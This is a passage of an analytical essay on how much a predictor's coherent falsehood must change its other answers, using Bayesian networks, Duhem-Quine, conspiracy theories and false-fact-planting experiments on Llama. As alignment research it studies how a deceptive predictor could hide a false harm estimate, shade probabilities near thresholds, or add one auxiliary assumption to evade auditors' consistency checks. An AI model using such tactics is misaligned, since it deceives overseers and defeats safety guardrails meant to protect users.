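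Some predictors accept compound questions, such as whether most of the statements on some level are true. When such a predictor carries the falsehood through, it moves 0.3 of the total probability from one value of the root to the other. If the root's two values were equally likely at the start, the largest change in any answer about a level is 0.3 times the difference between the probability that the best guess of the root from that level is right and the probability that it is wrong.

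In the tree with a contrast of 0.8, every level therefore has some compound question whose answer changes by at least 0.21. This holds even 30 links down, where the probability of any single statement changes by less than 0.0004. In the tree with a contrast of 0.5, no question about the twentieth level alone, however complex, has an answer that changes by more than 0.024. An auditor who asks only about single statements would see the change fade in both trees, even though it persists in the answers to compound questions in the 0.8 tree.

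These bounds assume links that flip true to false as often as false to true. Most real links are lopsided. For example, most villagers stay healthy even when their well is contaminated, and they rarely fall ill when it is clean. Mossel and Peres (2003) prove in *Information flow on trees* that with lopsided links, the number of true statements on a distant level still becomes uninformative below the threshold, but the exact arrangement of true and false statements can sometimes remain informative.

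### Unequal links and loops

When links differ in strength, we multiply the contrasts along the path from A, so a single weak link shrinks the change in every answer beyond it. In the tree with a contrast of 0.8, weakening one of the three links at the top to 0.1 reduces the number of answers on that branch that move by at least 0.01 from about 7.2 million to 121.

Trees can also branch unevenly, so Evans and colleagues replace b with the tree's branching number. This number determines whether an unbroken path can still run on forever after links are cut at random. If each link is kept with probability p, such a path can exist when p is above 1 divided by the branching number, but not when p is below it. A tree with three branches everywhere has a branching number of 3. A tree that grows just as fast but concentrates its growth in a few places can have a lower one, so counting the statements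 on each level may exaggerate how well a change spreads.

Loops matter more, since statements about the real world rarely form a tree. Several routes may connect two statements, and their contributions can add up or cancel. Suppose news of a release also leads the council to deliver bottled water, and the deliveries lower the probability of illness by as much as the contaminated wells raise it. The probability of illness is then 0.075 with or without a release, so its contrast is zero. Shading A would therefore change the answers about the wells and the deliveries but not the answer about illness.

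A change can travel further when routes reinforce each other than it could in a tree. Evans and colleagues quote an earlier bound for circuits with unreliable parts, which limits the information that reaches the outputs to a sum over every path to them. With a contrast of 0.5 per link, one path of six links adds at most 0.5¹² = 0.00024 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) A hundred such paths could add as much as 0.024 nats.

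But loops also put fewer distinct statements within reach, because many paths lead to the same place. A point on a square grid has only 480 others within fifteen links, compared with 21.5 million in the tree. Polyanskiy (2020), in *Information and inference on trees*, considers broadcasting on grids where every connection is noisy and each node can combine what it receives by any fixed rule. He conjectures that on a two-dimensional grid no rule gets the original bit to the distant edge, however low the noise, but that in three or more dimensions some rule does if the noise is low enough. How far a falsehood reaches may therefore depend as much on the overall shape of the connections as on their strength.

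### A cap on unrelated answers

The millions of statements in the tree all descend from A, so they are correlated with one another. The number of mutually uncorrelated statements that one falsehood can move is much smaller and doesn't depend on the network.

Let r be the correlation between A and another statement B. The shift in P(B) under Jeffrey's rule can be written as

δ × r × √(P(B)(1 − P(B))) / √(P(A)(1 − P(A))).

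The square root in the numerator is at most ½. The square of r is the share of the variation in A that B accounts for. Statements that are uncorrelated with each other account for separate shares, and the shares can't add up to more than the whole, a result known as Bessel's inequality. It follows that the number of mutually uncorrelated statements whose answers move by more than ε is at most

δ² / (4ε² P(A)(1 − P(A))).

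In the river example, when ε is 0.05, the bound is 0.09 / (4 × 0.0025 × 0.16) = 56.25, or at most 56 answers. When ε is 0.01, the bound rises to 1,406.

Consider a committee of 101 people, each equally likely to vote for or against a motion, independently of the others. A predictor reports a probability of 0.2 that the motion passes, instead of the honest 0.5, and carries the change through to its other answers. Its probability that any given member votes for the motion then falls from 0.5 to 0.476, so 101 answers change, each by a small amount. On a committee of 10,001 members, each answer would fall by only 0.0024. In general, an outcome that depends on many independent facts can depend only slightly on most of them.

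A single falsehood can change many answers at once only within a cluster of statements that already vary together, as the fish and the wells do. This supports the worry that many false answers may amount to few independent errors, but it doesn't settle the matter. Bessel's inequality is about how facts vary together under the honest distribution, while m_H in Bengio and colleagues' argument concerns how errors vary together across predictors that training might produce. A predictor can get two unrelated facts wrong together if it handles both with the same faulty computation.

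### A limit on every answer

The shifts so far have been in plain probabilities, which can never move by more than A does, since no contrast exceeds 1 in size. Conditional probabilities can move by much more. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2002) gives an example in which somebody reports that people are leaving a building, but there is no smoke. The probability that a person tampered with the fire alarm is 0.02 before this evidence and 0.50 after it. Shading the first figure up by 0.016, to 0.036, raises the second by 0.15, to 0.65.

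On the log-odds scale the two changes are the same size. Going from 0.02 to 0.036 multiplies the odds by about 1.85, and so does going from 0.50 to 0.65. Chan and Darwiche prove that changing one probability for a yes-or-no variable in a network moves no answer further in log-odds than it moves that probability.

For comparing two whole distributions, Chan and Darwiche use a distance that *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2004) applies to networks. It compares the old and new probabilities of every possible world w:

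d = ln max(P′(w)/P(w)) − ln min(P′(w)/P(w)).

The odds of any answer, conditional or not, then change by a factor of at most eᵈ. Under Jeffrey's rule the ratio P′(w)/P(w) takes only two values, which are 2.5 and 0.625 in the river example, so d = ln(2.5/0.625) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The log-odds of A fall by the same amount, as its odds drop from 4:1 to 1:1. The odds of dead fish fall by a factor of 2.85, those of a faulty valve by 1.65 and those of illness by 1.33. The odds of A change by the full factor of 4 even when they are conditional. Given a faulty valve, for example, the odds of a release fall from 19:1 to 4.75:1, and the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.83.

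This limit doesn't apply to a contained revision. In the scaled version, the probability of a release given a faulty valve, dead fish and contaminated wells falls from 0.999 to 0.62, a 617-fold change in the odds.

The limit matters for the guardrail, which compares log-odds. Carrying a falsehood through can spread it over many answers, but can't turn a small falsehood, measured in log-odds, into a large one. For example, a predictor could try to hide a false harm estimate by misreporting the probability of some innocuous fact and letting the estimate follow from it. Lowering the harm estimate from 30 percent to 1 percent cuts the odds of harm by a factor of about 42, so the predictor has to change the odds of the innocuous fact by at least as much. If the honest probability of that fact is 0.5, the predictor must report something below 0.024 or above 0.976.

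The false number may still look harmless when written as a probability. Few people would notice a change from 0.0001 to 0.0042, though it also multiplies the odds by about 42.

### How many numbers matter in real networks

Engineers who build networks like the river example ask the related question of which input probabilities have to be accurate. They answer it with sensitivity analysis, which involves varying the inputs and seeing how the outputs change. The inputs, called parameters, are the conditional probabilities attached to the arrows and the plain probabilities of statements without a cause.

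Early experiments by Pradhan and colleagues (1996) on networks for medical diagnosis suggested that small errors in the parameters hardly matter. Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2000), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, thought the evidence did not justify a firm conclusion. Chan and Darwiche found networks more sensitive than the early work implied. They explained much of the difference by noting that the experiments had confirmed robustness for diagnoses that were at least 90 percent likely given the symptoms, and that a fixed change in log-odds moves a probability near 0 or 1 less than one near one half.

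The fire alarm network, which has six variables and twelve independent parameters, shows that an answer may respond strongly to only a few parameters. Chan and Darwiche's program searched for single-parameter changes that would raise the probability of tampering, given a report and no smoke, from 0.50 to at least 0.65. Only two parameters could do this, and no change to any one of the other ten, however large, would have been enough. One of the two was the prior probability of tampering. The other was the probability of a report when nobody is leaving, which had to fall from 0.01 to 0.0047.

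Such searches are laborious in larger networks. In *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, Van der Gaag and Renooij (2001) studied a cancer network with about 1,000 parameters. One analysis produced nearly 5,000 formulas, each relating an output to an input, and they ran more than 150 such analyses with data from real patients.

Varying many parameters at once gives a more compact result. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024) built a network of 15 variables and 588 parameters from 30,985 responses to a European survey about the Covid-19 pandemic. They treated 55 parameters as uncertain and measured how much each contributed to the uncertainty in one answer, the probability that a respondent expected serious economic consequences for their country. The four most influential parameters accounted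 for about 84 percent of the variance by themselves, and the first alone for 56 percent.

The exact shares look unreliable. A plain probability is linear in each parameter when the others are fixed, and the study gave all 55 parameters the same variance, so each parameter's own share should be proportional to the square of its slope. In the published table, the parameter with the largest share has a slope of 0.0013, while the next one has a much smaller share but a slope about 80 times as steep. The shares and slopes both suggest that only a few parameters matter, since just two of the 20 slopes listed exceed 0.05, but they differ on which ones.

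These studies measure how many inputs affect one answer, but we want to know how many answers one false statement affects. We can estimate this by counting the pairs of inputs and answers in which the input noticeably affects the answer. If every answer depends noticeably on at most four of 55 parameters, then a parameter noticeably affects, on average, at most 4/55, or 7 percent, of the answers. This is only an average, and the same four parameters might affect every answer while the other 51 affect none.

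Parameters also do not correspond exactly to statements. Changing the parameter of a statement with no cause in the network, such as the valve fault, is the same as applying Jeffrey's rule to that statement. Changing the parameters of a statement that has causes, such as the release, resembles an intervention because it leaves the causes unchanged.

### The cost of carrying a falsehood through

Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a new distribution P′ and an old one P, it is the sum over all possible worlds of

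P′(w) × ln(P′(w)/P(w)).

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. When P′ differs from P in its probability for A, the sum splits into two parts. One is the relative entropy for A alone, which the falsehood fixes. In the river example it is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 nats.

The other part measures how much the probabilities given A and given not-A have changed. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if none of them have changed. Jeffrey's rule keeps them all the same, so of all the coherent ways to report 0.5 for A, it departs least from the honest distribution. The scaled contained revision leaves far more of the familiar answers unchanged, but departs from the honest distribution by 0.89 nats.

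For a single shaded proposition, Jeffrey's rule and minimizing relative entropy give the same probabilities, but that agreement doesn't make the rule a mere by-product of the minimization. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (1992), by the mathematician Carl Wagner, extends the rule to evidence that only sets limits on some probabilities, and the natural extension need not minimize relative entropy in those cases.

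The size of the revision, 0.223 nats, doesn't depend on how many answers change. It stays the same after attaching to A the tree with 21.5 million noticeable changes, because the revision only reweights two cases.

Training may penalize the change differently. A common penalty for a probabilistic answer is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. If the honest probabilities are correct, a predictor that lowers the probability of A to 0.5 and carries the change through incurs an extra loss of 0.193 nats, on average, each time training scores its probability for a complete description of the river. This extra loss is the relative entropy with the two distributions exchanged, and Jeffrey's rule minimizes it too. If training scores the six statements as separate questions, the extra losses add up to 0.39 nats, and every further statement whose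 answer changes adds to the total.

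## Are isolated facts cheap and central facts costly to falsify?

When a predictor falsifies one probability and adjusts its other answers to match, the relative entropy between its original and falsified distributions is the same whether one other answer changes or a million do. This conflicts with the common intuition that a predictor can easily falsify an isolated fact, but would have to rewrite nearly everything else to falsify a densely connected one. The intuition combines how much evidence bears on a fact with how many other answers depend on it, and these need not go together.

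### Evidence and dependents

Probability theory treats evidence and dependents alike, because correlation is symmetric. Dead fish are evidence of a solvent release once somebody has found them, and before that they are something to predict from the release. But we measure evidence by how close everything else, taken together, comes to settling A, and dependents by how many answers would change if the probability of A changed.

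| Fact | Evidence bearing on it | Answers depending on it |
|---|---|---|
| The combination of a private safe | One slip of paper | Few |
| A king's secret marriage | Almost none | Many |
| The score of a minor football match | Many separate reports | Few |
| The law of gravity | A huge amount | A huge number |

The safe's combination is the kind of isolated fact that seems easy to falsify. If the predictor's only evidence for it is one slip of paper, the predictor can report a different combination and change few other answers besides the one about whether the slip is accurate.

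Suppose a king may have married in secret, years before his public wedding, and no record survives. If he did, the public marriage was void, its children were illegitimate, and the crown may have gone to the wrong people for generations. A predictor that raises the probability of the secret marriage from 0.1 to 0.6 must revise many answers about titles and heirs to stay consistent. But no record contradicts any of the new answers, so the probability is easy to falsify even though many other answers depend on it.

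The football match is the reverse. Almost nothing else depends on whether it ended 1–1 or 2–1, but several newspapers reported the score, the referee filed a report, and the league table includes the points. A predictor that misstates the score must also change its answers about each of those records.

The law of gravity has both kinds of connection, as do most facts that people call central. This may be why the intuition seems natural.

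### What containment costs

The cost of a contained revision, which keeps every answer that leaves A out, depends on the evidence. If x stands for a complete state of the evidence, the probabilities P(x) stay as they were, and the relative entropy is the sum over all x of

P(x) × [P′(A given x) ln(P′(A given x)/P(A given x)) + P′(not-A given x) ln(P′(not-A given x)/P(not-A given x))].

The expression in square brackets measures how much the probability of A changes in one state of the evidence, and the sum averages this change over the states. The contained revision with the smallest average change multiplies the odds of A by the same factor in every state.

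Suppose a laboratory has tested the river for solvent, and the predictor hasn't seen the result. The honest probability of a release is 0.8, but the predictor reports 0.5 without changing its answer about what the laboratory found.

If the test is worthless, the probability of a release is 0.8 whatever the result. The predictor lowers it to 0.5 for both results, for a penalty of 0.22 nats. Making its other answers consistent with the falsehood would give the same penalty, because none of them would need to change.

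If the test is good, a positive result leaves the probability of a release at 0.99 and a negative one leaves it at 0.01. For the average to be 0.8, the probability q of a positive result must satisfy 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.8, so q is 0.806. To bring the average down to 0.5 while keeping q the same, the predictor has to lower the probability of a release given a positive result from 0.99 to about 0.62. In that state the cost is

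0.62 × ln(0.62/0.99) + 0.38 × ln(0.38/0.01) = 1.09 nats.

Multiplying by 0.806 gives 0.88 nats. A negative result adds only about 0.002, because the probability of a release was already close to zero.

If the test is nearly perfect, the two probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.0001, and q is 0.800. The predictor has to lower 0.9999 to 0.625, a divergence of 2.79 nats in that state and 2.2 nats on average.

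| Probability of a release after a positive or negative result | Cost of reporting 0.5 | Cost of reporting 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.007 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.064 |
| 0.9999 or 0.0001 | 2.2 | 0.27 |

Better evidence therefore makes a contained revision larger. Once the test is good, making it ten times more reliable adds about 0.3 × ln 10 = 0.7 nats to the size of the revision needed to report 0.5. With a perfect test, a positive result is impossible without a release, so the size becomes infinite and no contained revision exists. The predictor then has to lower its probability of a positive result.

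Carrying the falsehood through takes 0.22 nats in all three cases because it changes the answer about the laboratory. With the good test, the probability of a positive result falls from 0.81 to 0.52. The remaining 0.66 nats needed for containment come from leaving that answer unchanged. In the original river example, where the evidence is the valve, the fish, the wells and the villagers' health, the smallest contained revision takes 0.63 nats.

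These figures measure how implausible the false answers are, judged by the honest ones. Over a long run of n similar factories, the chance that events would match the false probabilities shrinks roughly like e⁻ⁿᴰ, where D is the figure. For 20 factories, this chance is about 1 in 90 when D is 0.22 and less than 1 in 10¹⁹ when D is 2.2.

Training with a log loss penalizes containment much less. Suppose the predictor multiplies every probability of a release by 0.625. When a release has occurred, this adds ln(1/0.625) = 0.47 nats to its loss. Releases occur 80 percent of the time, so the average extra loss can't exceed 0.38 nats, however good the laboratory is. Carrying the falsehood through adds 0.19 nats. So training would favour carrying the falsehood through, but by a margin that stops growing as the evidence improves.

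All of this assumes that the predictor hasn't seen the evidence. Once it has read a nearly conclusive positive result, its honest probability of a release is 0.9999, and any coherent way of reporting 0.5 diverges from its honest distribution by at least 3.9 nats. Falsifying the football score requires a large divergence for the same reason, although hardly any other answers depend on it.

### Keeping a claim whatever happens

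A large penalty in nats doesn't mean that many answers have to change. The claim that nearly all answers must change is about their number, and the philosophers best known for arguing that our beliefs form a connected whole give it little support.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. To predict anything, a physicist has to combine it with auxiliary hypotheses, such as assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, at least one of these hypotheses is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives his example of an experiment by Léon Foucault. The theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault found the opposite. Duhem replied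 that the fault might lie in an assumption about how water acts on the particles. He thought physicists could have developed a particle theory of light that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to.

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended the argument from physics to all beliefs. He held that we can keep believing any statement, whatever we observe, if we make "drastic enough adjustments" elsewhere in our beliefs. For example, someone who sees no brick houses on Elm Street could keep believing they are there by claiming to be hallucinating.

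This is a claim about what is possible. It doesn't imply that many adjustments are needed, and Quine says we could choose among many different ones. He also says we naturally disturb the whole system as little as possible, so we would usually just change our minds about the houses. We can also adjust the statements that connect other statements, much as a contained revision changes mainly conditional answers. Quine later regretted stating the view so strongly. By 1991 he was writing that we test a cluster of sentences just large enough to imply something observable, rather than the whole of science, against observation.

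Astronomers have protected a central law by changing very little. When Uranus departed from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. In 1846 observers found Neptune less than one degree from its predicted position, as the philosopher Donald Gillies recounts. Astronomers tried the same strategy on a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein's general relativity explained it. In both cases astronomers could keep the law by adding one assumption, whether or not that assumption was true.

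### Which assumption takes the blame

The philosopher Jon Dorling gave a probabilistic version of Duhem's problem. His main example is the Moon, whose motion appeared to be speeding up very slowly. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, but Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected prediction disagreed with the observations. Most astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and other disturbances were too small to matter.

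Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, gives the theory T an initial probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis H a probability of 0.6, and treats the two as independent. He then estimates how likely the observation is under each combination. If T and H are both true, the observation can't occur. If H is false, an unknown disturbance is at work and the observation is equally likely with or without T. If T is false and H is true, a rival theory has to explain the observation, and Dorling estimates that only 2 percent of the rivals, weighted by plausibility, would do so.

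| Theory T | Auxiliary H | Initial probability | Relative fit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.4012. The new probability of the theory is 0.36/0.4012 = 0.897, slightly lower than before. The new probability of the auxiliary is 0.0012/0.4012 = 0.003, and its odds have fallen by a factor of 500.

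The auxiliary loses most of its probability even when it starts out more probable than the theory. With the two starting values exchanged, so that the theory begins at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56 and the auxiliary falls to 0.067. The theory loses little because almost all of its rivals also fail to explain the observation.

A theory can lose most of its probability when its rivals explain the observation that contradicts it. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They improved, and most rival theories could easily account for that. If a theory starts with a probability of 0.9 and its auxiliary assumption with 0.99, and every rival fits the observation, the theory's probability falls to 0.08. A predictor that kept the theory at 0.9 would be blaming the failed prediction on an assumption it had been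 nearly sure of.

Michael Strevens proposed a different treatment, which isolates the effect that evidence has by refuting the combination of T and H. It updates only on the fact that they aren't both true:

P(T given not both) = P(T) × (1 − P(H)) / (1 − P(T) × P(H)),

when T and H are initially independent. The two methods can disagree about which hypothesis to blame.

| Initial probabilities of theory and auxiliary | After Dorling's update | After Strevens's update |
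|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.897 and 0.003 | 0.78 and 0.13 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.56 and 0.067 | 0.13 and 0.78 |

In Strevens's model, the less probable hypothesis loses more probability. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two models, favors Dorling's. Dorling's update also seems better for a predictor deciding what to believe about the Moon, because it uses what the observation implies about rival theories. Strevens's is useful when two claims conflict and nothing else is known about how well their alternatives fit.

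Dorling's numbers are rough guesses about what nineteenth-century astronomers would have bet. Hartmann (2024) doubts that the philosopher Imre Lakatos would have been impressed by the solution as a reconstruction of history, and other critics say that it only replaces the original problem with that of justifying the probabilities. This objection is serious when the aim is to show that past scientists were rational, but it matters less here because a predictor outputs its own probabilities.

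Under either method, revising a single auxiliary hypothesis can reconcile a central theory with one conflicting observation. Gershman (2019) uses the same Bayesian framework to examine why people's central beliefs resist contrary evidence. A predictor that falsifies its probability for a central theory T can make the same kind of revision. Its report for T is already fixed, so it can adjust only its probability for the auxiliary H or its answer about the observation.

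### Distrusting more and more sources

If several observations conflict with a falsehood, the predictor may need several auxiliaries, as in conspiracy theories. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) discusses the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. The bombing killed 168 people, and Timothy McVeigh was convicted of it. According to one popular theory, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms knew of the plot, failed to stop it and covered up their failure.

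At first the theory implicates only those agents and their immediate superiors. But the FBI investigated the bombing and reported no such cover-up, so the theory must also implicate the FBI. It must implicate journalists too, since they would have come across evidence and kept quiet. A believer has to count each new source that fails to confirm the conspiracy as part of it.

Keeley objects to such theories because believers have to distrust more and more people and institutions. We rely on similar institutions for most of what we know, including that gold is an element and that the platypus is a mammal. Keeley quotes the writer Robert Anton Wilson, who argues that a conspiracy able to deceive us about six million deaths could deceive us about anything, so a Holocaust denier has little reason to believe that the Second World War happened either. Keeley doesn't fault the theories for being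 unfalsifiable, because people who hide something really do plant misleading evidence, and a strict insistence on falsifiability could have ended the Watergate investigation too early.

This is the best argument for a near-total rewrite, but it describes what a reasonable person would have to do, and coherence requires less. A predictor could hold that newspapers and archives are reliable about everything except one event. A reasonable person would doubt these sources more generally, but the exception, though arbitrary, would limit how many other answers must change.

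The penalty for the exception depends on whether the sources can fail together. Suppose each source is right 95 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent. Each report multiplies or divides the odds of A by 19. In worlds where A is true, a report raises the log-odds of A by 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65 on average. Lowering A from 0.8 to 0.5 by containment moves 0.3 of the total probability against these reports, so each additional source eventually adds about 0.3 × 2.65 = 0.8 nats to the penalty.

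A conspiracy makes all the sources wrong for one reason. Suppose an honest predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to somebody having made every source report A, whether or not it is true. The probability of A can then never exceed 0.999975, however many sources agree, and the number of nats that containment requires levels off at about 2.65.

Keeley also argues that such a conspiracy is unlikely because the more people it needs, the more likely one of them is to talk, if only to a lover or a relative. Each halving of the chance that everyone stays silent raises the limit by 0.3 × ln 2 = 0.2 nats. A large conspiracy therefore raises the limit a lot because it is improbable, even if the predictor can describe it in one sentence.

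### A false law of gravity

A law of nature should be the hardest case for the view that a predictor can falsify a central fact without changing many other answers. Suppose a predictor's answer is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Does the length of the year then change, or does some mechanism preserve it? Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise this question in *Believe It or Not*, where they implanted the inverse-cube law and other false facts in a language model.

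The predictor could first try to preserve the year by choosing a new gravitational constant that keeps the Sun's pull at the Earth's distance the same. But under an inverse-cube law, the period of a circular orbit grows with the square of its radius, instead of the actual 3/2 power. Mars would take 2.3 years to orbit the Sun instead of 1.9, and Jupiter would take 27 instead of 12. With the Earth's mass unchanged, the month would last about a day and a half, and a stone at the Earth's surface would fall with about 23,000 times its real acceleration.

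Dividing the Earth's mass by 23,000 would make a stone fall at the correct rate again, but the month would then last about 212 days. The planets would not stay in their orbits either. Under a pure inverse-cube attraction, a planet on a circular orbit that is pushed even slightly towards or away from the Sun keeps moving in that direction until it falls into the Sun or escapes.

A predictor that carried the law through would therefore have to change its answers about planets, tides, satellites and the weight of everyday objects, and then about the existence of life. That is close to a total rewrite. But the predictor has an alternative, which is to add a second force between any two bodies of masses M and m at a distance r. If G is the real constant and G′ the invented one, the second force is an attraction of

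GMm/r² − G′Mm/r³,

which becomes a repulsion wherever the expression is negative. The two forces add up to GMm/r², so every body moves exactly as it does now. The answers about the year, the tides and falling stones all stay the same.

Coherence requires surprisingly few changes here. Let T be the inverse-cube law, H the statement that no other force noticeably affects the planets, and E the statement that the planets move as astronomers have recorded. The three can't all be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. If the predictor reports 0.5 for T and keeps E at 0.9999, it has to lower its probability for H to 0.5001 or less. Among these statements, H is the only answer besides T that has to change. A longer query set would force more changes, since people could ask about the inverse-square law, a second force, or what would happen if that force disappeared. But these questions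 are mostly about the names and sources of forces. Far more questions are about what we would see, and their answers can stay the same.

One reader of *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, who invents false but internally consistent versions of reality as a hobby, remarked that the inventor always overlooks some fact. A liar who prepares each false answer by hand does risk this. The second force avoids the problem because it is defined from the correct motion, so it gives the right answer even for orbits the inventor never considered.

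One could fairly object that this is barely a false law. If the two forces always add up to ordinary gravity, the predictor has perhaps only split gravity in two and given one part the old name. Still, its answer to the original question is false, and someone who relied on that answer alone could make bad predictions.

An inverse-cube law is also extremely implausible. If its honest probability is one in a trillion, raising that to 0.5 requires a divergence of at least 13 nats from the honest distribution, about 60 times as much as lowering the probability of the release from 0.8 to 0.5. A false law can require much less divergence if it differs from the real one only where few measurements exist. Another reader of the essay gave the example of MOND, a proposed change to Newton's dynamics at very small accelerations.

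Coherence therefore does not require a near-total rewrite. A predictor can usually keep a central falsehood by changing the answers that connect it to the evidence, sometimes with one well-chosen auxiliary assumption. A predictor that carries the falsehood through to its consequences without adding such an assumption comes closer to needing a near-total rewrite. Central facts are hard to falsify because the evidence for them is strong. The number of other answers that depend on them does not by itself make them harder to falsify.

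### Cheap falsehoods with serious consequences

The other half of the intuition, that a predictor can falsify an isolated fact without changing many other answers, holds up better. But such a falsehood can still do serious harm. If a safe contains the only supply of an antidote, a false combination could kill somebody without contradicting anything else the predictor says. A false forecast about one user whom the predictor barely knows could also do serious harm without contradicting its other answers. In such cases, comparing the predictor's answers with each other would be nearly useless. For the safe, a second written copy of the combination or a locksmith would help far more than asking the predictor related questions.

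Bengio and colleagues mostly leave such cases aside in their safety argument, but their design includes one protection that doesn't depend on connections between facts. They propose allowing a margin for the predictor's approximation error in decisions based on a threshold. If the system must withhold an answer whenever the probability of harm is 0.30 or more, and the error is at most 0.05, it should withhold the answer whenever the predictor gives 0.25 or more. The system would then still withhold the answer if the predictor lowered an honest estimate of 0.30 to 0.26.

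The bound on the error holds only with high probability, so the margin doesn't cover every case. Some queries may have larger errors, and one of those errors could be a falsehood about an isolated fact.

Small falsifications of uncertain probabilities are also hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. Suppose an auditor collects outcomes for many similar cases in which the honest probability is 0.30, and wants the outcomes to favour the honest figure over the reported one by 20 to 1. If the predictor reports 0.01, the auditor needs about four outcomes on average. If it reports 0.25, the auditor needs about 470. If the honest probability is 0.99 and the predictor reports 0.94, a shift of the same size, the auditor needs about 90, because outcomes vary less when the honest probability is close to 1.

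A small falsification also takes little to contain. With the good laboratory test, lowering the probability of the release from 0.8 to 0.75 takes 0.064 nats, compared with 0.88 nats for lowering it to 0.5.

But a small shading is useful only when the honest probability is already close to a threshold. If a harmful plan needs 10,000 shadings of 0.05 in the same direction, an auditor who can pool the outcomes will have far more than the 470 needed to detect the bias. But a plan that needs only one shading may leave the auditor with a single outcome, which would be almost no evidence.

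## What has been measured in language models

Researchers have planted false facts in language models and asked about the consequences. They have also tried to delete facts so thoroughly that a model can't work them out again. These experiments bear on our question only indirectly, because the researchers change the facts from outside, usually with a lot of training. The models were also incoherent before these changes. If a planted fact changes some related answers but not others, the result may be something like a contained revision, or the answers may simply be inconsistent.

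The experiments also don't measure the minimum number of answers that must change, which we can calculate. They record which answers did change, usually on questions that the researchers chose because the fact ought to affect them. They can therefore show how often a model changes its other answers to fit a falsehood.

### Planting a false fact

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, including the inverse-cube law of gravity, one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They sorted the facts into four levels of plausibility.

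| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Honeybees defending their colony fly faster than 80 miles per hour |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ended | 5 | Syria's government crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

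The researchers compared three ways of planting a fact. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions a model reads before a conversation starts. The researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used the AlphaEdit algorithm, which changes the weights that link a subject to an object, so that "the capital of France" leads to "Rome". For synthetic document finetuning, another model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook chapters and other texts that treat the fact as true. The researchers then trained Llama on these texts and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The invented documents totaled about 20 million tokens (word fragments) per fact.

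Prompting is the closest of the three to shading. A prompted model still has what it learned about the subject but gives a different answer. Training on documents may replace the original estimate, so that the false answer becomes the model's honest one.

### How far the falsehoods spread

The researchers then asked questions that never mentioned the planted fact. One false fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). A model with this fact had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for hot equipment in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on oven maintenance. The last task is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from several guessed quantities, and the temperature affects it only through how long ovens last. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers excluded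 ambiguous answers.

Prompting and document training both spread the falsehoods to such questions, but direct editing mostly did not. On practical tasks such as the oven code, the prompted and document-trained models used the false fact consistently unless it was egregious. Some falsehoods also changed answers on distant topics. For example, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

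The scores don't show how much an answer changed. One planted fact was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked the models to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The document-trained model estimated $66 million and cited the invented research as a reason for the demand. The directly edited model didn't mention the research and estimated $23.4 million. The difference can't safely be read as the size of the shift that the falsehood caused, because the prompted model also cited the invented effect and estimated $23 million. The difference may have come from the models' guesses about enrolment.

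Document training also changed answers to unrelated questions. For example, one model had learned a false account of how the US Food and Drug Administration assessed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The account had become so prominent that the model brought up Relyvrio when asked what to consider before choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages, and starting each invented document with a fixed label that the model was not trained to produce, reduced the problem but did not fully remove it.

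The spread depended heavily on the variety of the documents. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them, starting from paraphrases of a single description. Greater variety made little difference to scores on direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved scores on indirect questions. A model can therefore learn to state a falsehood without learning what follows from it. The descriptions used to generate the documents included some of the fact's implications, so a model may have read some of them in training rather than inferred them.

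### One small change to the weights

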